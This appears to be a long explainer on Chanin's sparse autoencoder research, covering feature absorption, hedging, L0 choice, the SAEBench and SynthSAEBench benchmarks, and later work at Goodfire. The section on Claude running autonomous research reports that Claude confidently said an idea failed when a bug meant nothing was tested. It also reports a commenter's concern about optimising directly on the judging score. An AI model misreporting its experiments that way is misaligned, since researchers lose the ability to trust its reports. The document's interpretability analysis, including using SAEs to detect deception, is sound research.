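Chanin and colleagues first published the paper at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop on interpretable AI, with the four participants and Bloom as authors. In that version, they described absorption as a likely consequence of training for sparsity. For the final version, they added the proof, the toy models and the tests on Qwen and Llama, and Satvik Golechha joined as an author. NeurIPS 2025 selected the paper for a talk, which the conference programme lists for 4 December.

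Meanwhile, absorption had become a standard test of SAE quality. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) made it one of the eight measures in *SAEBench*, which they ran on more than 200 SAEs of seven types. Chanin and Demian Till wrote the absorption test, changing the original rule to cover the cases it had missed.

The new test doesn't zero any latents. It measures how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction, which works at every layer. For a token that the probe gets right, and on which the main latents supply less of that direction than the activation contains, the score is

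A / (A + M)

where M is the main latents' contribution and A is the absorbing latents' contribution. Suppose the main latents supply 2 units of the S direction and other latents supply 6. The score is 6/8, or 0.75, whereas the original rule would have counted no absorption because a main latent fired. SAEBench averages this score over all the tokens that the probe gets right.

Karvonen and colleagues also found that absorption fell as L0 rose. Absorption increased with width for every type of SAE, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs.

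A drawback of the change is that the new score doesn't show that the model uses the absorbed direction. The published settings are also very permissive, and count any latent outside the main group that contributes positively along the probe's direction. In *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, kubadvorak ran both tests on whether a word has a capital letter. The SAEBench approach gave 0.12, compared with 0.03 for a random direction, and the original test gave zero. This is one blogger's result on one property, but it suggests that the two tests can disagree outside spelling.

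Chanin later audited the benchmark in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its other measures. The remaining measures were noisier than people had assumed, so small differences in absorption scores may be noise.

### Can an SAE detect deception?

One hope for SAEs is that they will reveal when a model is being deceptive. Chanin and colleagues argued that absorption makes latents unreliable for this purpose, where missing a case matters more than it does in spelling. A researcher might find a latent that fires on many examples of deception, label it a deception latent, and assume the model is not being deceptive whenever the latent doesn't fire. *sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption* gives the hypothetical example of a latent that has learned to detect deception except deception in 2027.

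Nobody in the project found such a latent. The worry is based on the argument that absorption can happen wherever one feature implies another, as "dog" implies "animal", and that such pairs are common. Most of the direct evidence still comes from tests on the first letters of words, although *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) has extended the test to families of concepts. Bloom thought absorption was just easiest to find in latents for single words. The team had also seen a broader latent, for words such as "assistance" and "help", that absorbed the features for both starting with A and starting with H.

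Forum readers mostly accepted the finding but disagreed about what to do about it. One objection to tied SAEs was that they are much less sparse on real models, while the latents of ordinary SAEs are mostly interpretable and useful. The reply, in the comments on *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, was that sparsity is only a proxy for the real goal of recovering the model's own features. Some features, such as "noun", may be present on many tokens, and an SAE that represents them properly will be less sparse.

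Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic had separated the encoder from the decoder because this helped SAEs distinguish similar features. The reply was that absorption also makes the two differ, so a difference can't by itself show that the SAE has learned better features. The reply also included a question about whether there were known cases in which separate weights give a more accurate result. Nobody had a specific example, though one reader warned that toy models may be too simple to show the benefit.

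A more practical objection was that absorption is dangerous only if researchers don't know about it. If they could reliably detect it, perhaps by comparing each latent's encoder and decoder, it would become an inconvenience. That seems right in principle, but both established tests start from a probe trained on labelled examples. A researcher with enough good labels to run either test for deception could use the probe itself to detect deception. Without those labels, the researcher still wouldn't know which cases the latent was missing.

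## What else goes wrong in sparse autoencoders, and what is Chanin working on now?

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bart Bussmann, Noa Nabeshima, Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda proposed in 2025, are meant to prevent absorption by training nested groups of latents together. In one of Chanin's versions, the groups are the first 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 latents, and then all 32,768. Each group has to rebuild the activation on its own, and the loss adds up the errors of all five. If the "starts with S" latent is in the first group and the "short" latent is only in later ones, the first group can't use the "short" latent, so training pushes the "starts with S" latent to fire on "short" as well.

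But the first group is itself a very narrow SAE, and Chanin had already seen narrow SAEs mix features in toy experiments. Chanin studied this problem as a fellow of MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a mentoring programme, working mainly with Adrià Garriga-Alonso. Garriga-Alonso co-authored the three resulting papers, listing FAR AI as an affiliation on the first and MATS on the other two. Garriga-Alonso was probably Chanin's mentor, though MATS's pages for the two later papers list Chanin as a fellow and Garriga-Alonso only as a co-author.

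### Feature hedging

Suppose an SAE has only one latent, which fires at strength 1 whenever feature 1 is present. Feature 2 is also present in 20% of those cases and never appears without feature 1. The two features' directions are at right angles, and both features have strength 1 when present. If the latent's decoder direction is exactly feature 1's direction, the squared error is 0 in the 80% of cases where feature 1 appears alone and 1 in the other 20%, so the average is 0.20.

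Now mix an amount m of feature 2 into the decoder direction. The SAE wrongly adds m of feature 2 in 80% of cases, but it misses only 1 − m in the rest:

error = 0.8m² + 0.2(1 − m)²

The error is lowest at m = 0.2, where it is 0.032 + 0.128 = 0.16. Training therefore favours the mixed direction over the correct one. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named the problem after this kind of compromise.

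They trained a single-latent SAE on the same two features and found about a quarter as much of feature 2 as of feature 1, in both the encoder and the decoder. The ratio is slightly more than 0.2 because a latent with some of feature 2 in its encoder activates more strongly when feature 2 is present. If the encoder and decoder use the same direction and the offsets are zero, the best ratio is 0.24.

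When the two features appeared independently, the latent was correct, and the decoder's fixed offset included 0.2 of feature 2, which is the best constant guess. The latent starts to mix the two features when the presence of feature 1 changes that guess. In one experiment, feature 2 appeared 20% of the time without feature 1 but only 10% of the time with it, and the latent included a negative amount of feature 2 to correct the offset.

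A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help in that case, or when feature 2 always came with feature 1, because the mixing didn't make the latent fire more often. It did help when the features had a weak positive correlation, because a mixed latent then also fired when feature 2 appeared alone.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Latents available | One for each feature | Too few for all the features |
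| Encoder and decoder | Differ | Contain a similar mixture |
| Relation between features | One implies the other | Any correlation |
| Effect of a wider SAE | Usually worse | Better |

To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, then continued training each one with and without 64 added latents. If an old latent had included part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should lose that part. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement along 64 random directions.

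On Gemma, this measure fell as the SAEs got wider. It was much higher in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, and still above zero at 65,536, the largest size they tried. In one SAE, they added a latent that came to track CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most along the new direction tracked "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets.

The example fits the theory well, but the random baseline may be too easy to beat. Real latents tend to point in the directions in which activations vary most, and ordinary differences between two training runs probably lie in those directions too. The trend with width is better evidence than the exact size of the effect.

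Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, whereas absorption subtracts it, so Chanin and colleagues gave each Matryoshka group its own weight in the loss so that the two errors could partly cancel. In a toy model with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group gave an almost perfect SAE. On Gemma, they made each group's weight a fixed fraction of the next larger group's. A fraction of about 0.75, which gives the five groups weights of 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1, beat both the ordinary SAE and the standard Matryoshka SAE on several measures.

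One of those measures was targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which zeroes the latents for a concept and checks whether this harms a probe for that concept more than it harms other probes. Another, spurious correlation removal (SCR), zeroes the latents for a misleading cue and checks whether a biased probe stops relying on it. SCR scores were better with larger fractions, and Chanin and colleagues couldn't explain the disagreement. Chanin's later audit advised against using either measure, so the improvement in sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can classify texts, is better evidence for the remedy. A single weight per group still can't balance every pair of features.

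### Why the wrong L0 mixes features

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that an SAE can hedge even if it has a latent for every feature, because too few latents can fire at once. If an activation contains eleven features and only five latents can fire, each of the five can reduce the error by including a little of the features that usually occur with its own, and a negative amount of those that rarely do. In their example, a latent for French poetry might include a meaningless negative amount of the Harry Potter feature.

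They tested this on synthetic activations with 50 features at right angles, of which 11 were present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50. With an L0 of 18, it still learned many correct latents but also some that mixed features, and with an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features. Starting with L0 too high and lowering it to 11 during training also recovered the right features, but starting too low did lasting damage to the latents.

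Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then built an SAE with the correct directions and restricted it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the SAE with mixed latents. They also proved that when L0 is too low, small changes to the correct solution can lower the error, so training moves away from the right features even if it starts with them.

This undermines the common practice of plotting SAEs' reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the type with less error at the same L0. Below the true L0, researchers who do this would reject a perfect SAE. The comparison is less misleading at or above the true L0, but nobody knows the true L0 for a language model.

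To estimate it, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how much the decoder directions overlap. If dᵢ is the direction of latent i, their score is

c_dec = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of latents

Latents that share parts of the same features point in more similar directions, which raises the c_dec score. In the toy model, the score was lowest at the true L0 of 11. Researchers can train SAEs at several values of L0 and compare their scores without labels.

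The results were less clear in language models. The score had a clear minimum on Llama 3.2 1B, but it was almost flat over a wide range of L0 on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. On both models, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing worked best near that point. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend c_dec mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low, and the agreement with probing supports that use. The agreement is weaker evidence for a single correct L0, since some latents in their SAEs seemed to fire too often while others fired too rarely.

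They also suspect that a low L0 helps explain why steering with SAE latents works poorly. Adding a mixed latent pushes the model towards many features at once, perhaps in combinations that never occur in real text. They didn't test this directly.

### A benchmark with known features

Each of these papers used its own small toy model, which made it hard to compare remedies. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) introduced a larger shared test with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Some features are much more common than others. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, where a specific feature such as "dog" appears only when a general one such as "animal" does. Others are correlated. On average, 34 features are present at once. The SAEs are deliberately too narrow, with only 4,096 latents.

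The benchmark has two main scores:

- F1 measures whether latents fire at the right times. The program matches each latent to the feature with the closest direction, checks when each is active, and averages the F1 scores over all latents.
- MCC, the mean correlation coefficient, measures whether the decoder directions are right. The program pairs latents with features one to one, choosing the pairs with the highest total similarity, and averages the absolute cosine similarity within each pair.

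The best SAE was a Matryoshka SAE, with an F1 score of about 0.88 and an MCC of 0.78. Linear probes for the 4,096 most common features reached an average F1 of 0.974. The SAEs fall short even though every feature here is a direction, which weakens the common defence that SAEs fail because language models don't store features as directions. Real models may also not store all features as directions, in which case SAEs have both problems.

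The benchmark also exposed a weakness in Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. They had the best reconstruction but poor F1 and MCC scores. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, reconstruction improved further while both feature scores fell. A more flexible encoder can evidently improve reconstruction by exploiting chance overlaps between directions, without finding the features.

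Synthetic data may lack properties of real models that nobody thought to include, and its designers have to guess the right amount of correlation or hierarchy. For this reason, Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench* documentation presents the benchmark as a complement to SAEBench. An SAE that fails on SynthSAEBench is unlikely to work on a language model, but succeeding on it doesn't show that the SAE will.

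### Claude's search for a better SAE

An SAE takes about 20 minutes to train on this benchmark, so Chanin gave the task to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. The post *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes running Claude in a loop, where each round it picked an idea, wrote the code, ran the experiment and wrote a report. By the next morning the F1 score had risen from 0.88 to 0.95, and within another day it reached 0.97. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84.

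Claude worked largely alone, but not all of the ideas were its own:

| Change | Where the idea came from |
|---|---|
| Start with a high L0 and lower it during training | An option in Chanin's code, which Claude tried unprompted |
| Stop the intermediate Matryoshka groups from influencing smaller ones during training | An option in Chanin's code, with a hint from Chanin |
| Sort latents by how often they fire before forming the groups | Chanin |
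| Refine the encoder's first answer (LISTA) | Claude, from a 2010 paper |
| Give slightly more weight to badly rebuilt activations | Claude, from a paper on rare concepts |

The LISTA step impressed Chanin most. An ordinary encoder makes one estimate of the latents' values and stops. Claude's version rebuilds the activation from that estimate, runs the remaining error through the encoder, and adds 0.3 times the result to the original values:

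h = W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc

r = x − b_dec − W_dec·top(h)

f = top(h + 0.3·W_enc r)

Here "top" keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero. In the earlier toy model with three features in two dimensions, the first estimate for "snake" was 0.5 for "starts with S" and 0.5 for "is an animal", although both features had a true strength of 1. The remaining error is (0.25, 0.43), which overlaps by 0.25 with each feature's direction, so the step raises both values to 0.575. The squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.18.

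Applying the correction step once worked best on the benchmark. Applying it more than three times made the SAE reconstruct better but track the features less well, much like the Matching Pursuit SAEs.

MCC has less room to rise than its maximum of 1 suggests. When Chanin trained a decoder with 4,096 latents on the true feature values, so that the encoder could make no mistakes, MCC was still only about 0.87. Hedging is a likely reason, because a decoder with too few latents can lower its error by mixing in the missing features, even if every latent fires at the right times.

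Claude's judgement was less impressive than its speed. In one round, a bug kept the experiment from testing anything, but Claude confidently reported that the idea didn't work. It also tended to keep building on its first successes until Chanin nudged it to try something different. Chanin compared it to "a really fast and extremely smart masters student" who needed some guidance.

A commenter objected that Claude had optimised directly for the score Chanin then used to judge it. An AI system can try so many ideas that some will look good by chance, and the commenter had seen this happen in automated research on probes, where a separate test set revealed it. Chanin agreed that there was probably a lot of this in the experiment, but thought such searches were still worthwhile if 90% of the results were noise and the other 10% contained a real insight.

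Random variation between training runs is tiny for most SAEs on this benchmark, so it can't explain much of the rise from 0.88 to 0.97. Overfitting to one synthetic model is a more plausible worry, and Chanin planned to build a varied set of models to check for it. Meanwhile, another reader's Claude agents had reached 0.989 on the same benchmark with a different method, which ran the encoder and then removed each active latent that wasn't helping the reconstruction.

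Results on language models were mixed at the time of the post. The LISTA step seemed to break SAEs at the 0.3 setting, and at lower settings Chanin couldn't tell its effect from noise. Chanin was almost certain that sorting latents by frequency helped, but hadn't proved it. Testing one change properly could cost more than $1,000 in computing.

Chanin's audit of SAEBench in May 2026 shows why those tests were inconclusive. Chanin scored the same SAEs repeatedly, followed others through training, and compared the measures with the known features of SynthSAEBench. At some settings, TPP and SCR scores fell during training, wrongly suggesting that an untrained SAE was better. A perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained ones. The most reliable measure was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of the original five, but it still did not reliably distinguish similar SAEs.

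### Work at Goodfire

By October 2026, Chanin had joined Goodfire, a company that uses interpretability to understand and design AI systems. A paper from that month lists Chanin's affiliations as UCL and Goodfire. The May audit lists Decode Research, MATS and UCL, so Chanin probably joined Goodfire between May and October. Neither paper gives a job title or says whether Chanin has finished the doctorate.

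One project aims to train wide SAEs with less memory. In an undated post on Goodfire's site, *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, chanind-goodfire reports training an SAE with 1,048,576 latents on a single GPU by storing some numbers with fewer bits. Using 16 bits for the weights did almost no harm. Using 8 bits for the running averages that guide training looked harmless in the 113 probing tasks, but it made the error about 23 times larger on a group of unusually large activations left out of training. Rounding those averages up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result right on average, reduced that error to about twice its normal size.

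The million-latent run lasted only 200 training steps, so it shows that an SAE of that size fits on the GPU, but not that it works well. Being able to train wider SAEs with less compute would help with hedging, though it could make absorption worse.

Chanin is third of nine authors on the October paper, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026). It returns to the encoder, replacing it with a repeated calculation called BeFOND. Each latent has a probability of being active. As one latent accounts for part of the activation, the probabilities of overlapping latents fall, just as evidence of rain makes a sprinkler a less likely cause of wet grass. The paper's training rule also compensates for rare features, which ordinary training learns slowly because they appear in few examples.

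On SynthSAEBench, BeFOND recovered features better than the standard SAEs, and its advantage grew as superposition increased. This is the opposite of what happened with Matching Pursuit, so a more flexible way of choosing latents doesn't necessarily overfit.

BeFOND also worked on a language model, which Claude's LISTA encoder had not clearly done. On Gemma 2 2B, it beat the other SAEs at sparse probing and at changing one fact about something without disturbing others. Its scores kept improving up to about 524,000 latents, while the others mostly levelled off. At that width, it matched Google DeepMind's public SAEs in probing after about 6 million training tokens, compared with their 8 billion. The reduction in computing is probably smaller than the reduction in tokens, because BeFOND needs several steps for every activation. The probing test held up best in Chanin's audit, so this is stronger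 evidence of progress than most earlier comparisons between SAEs.
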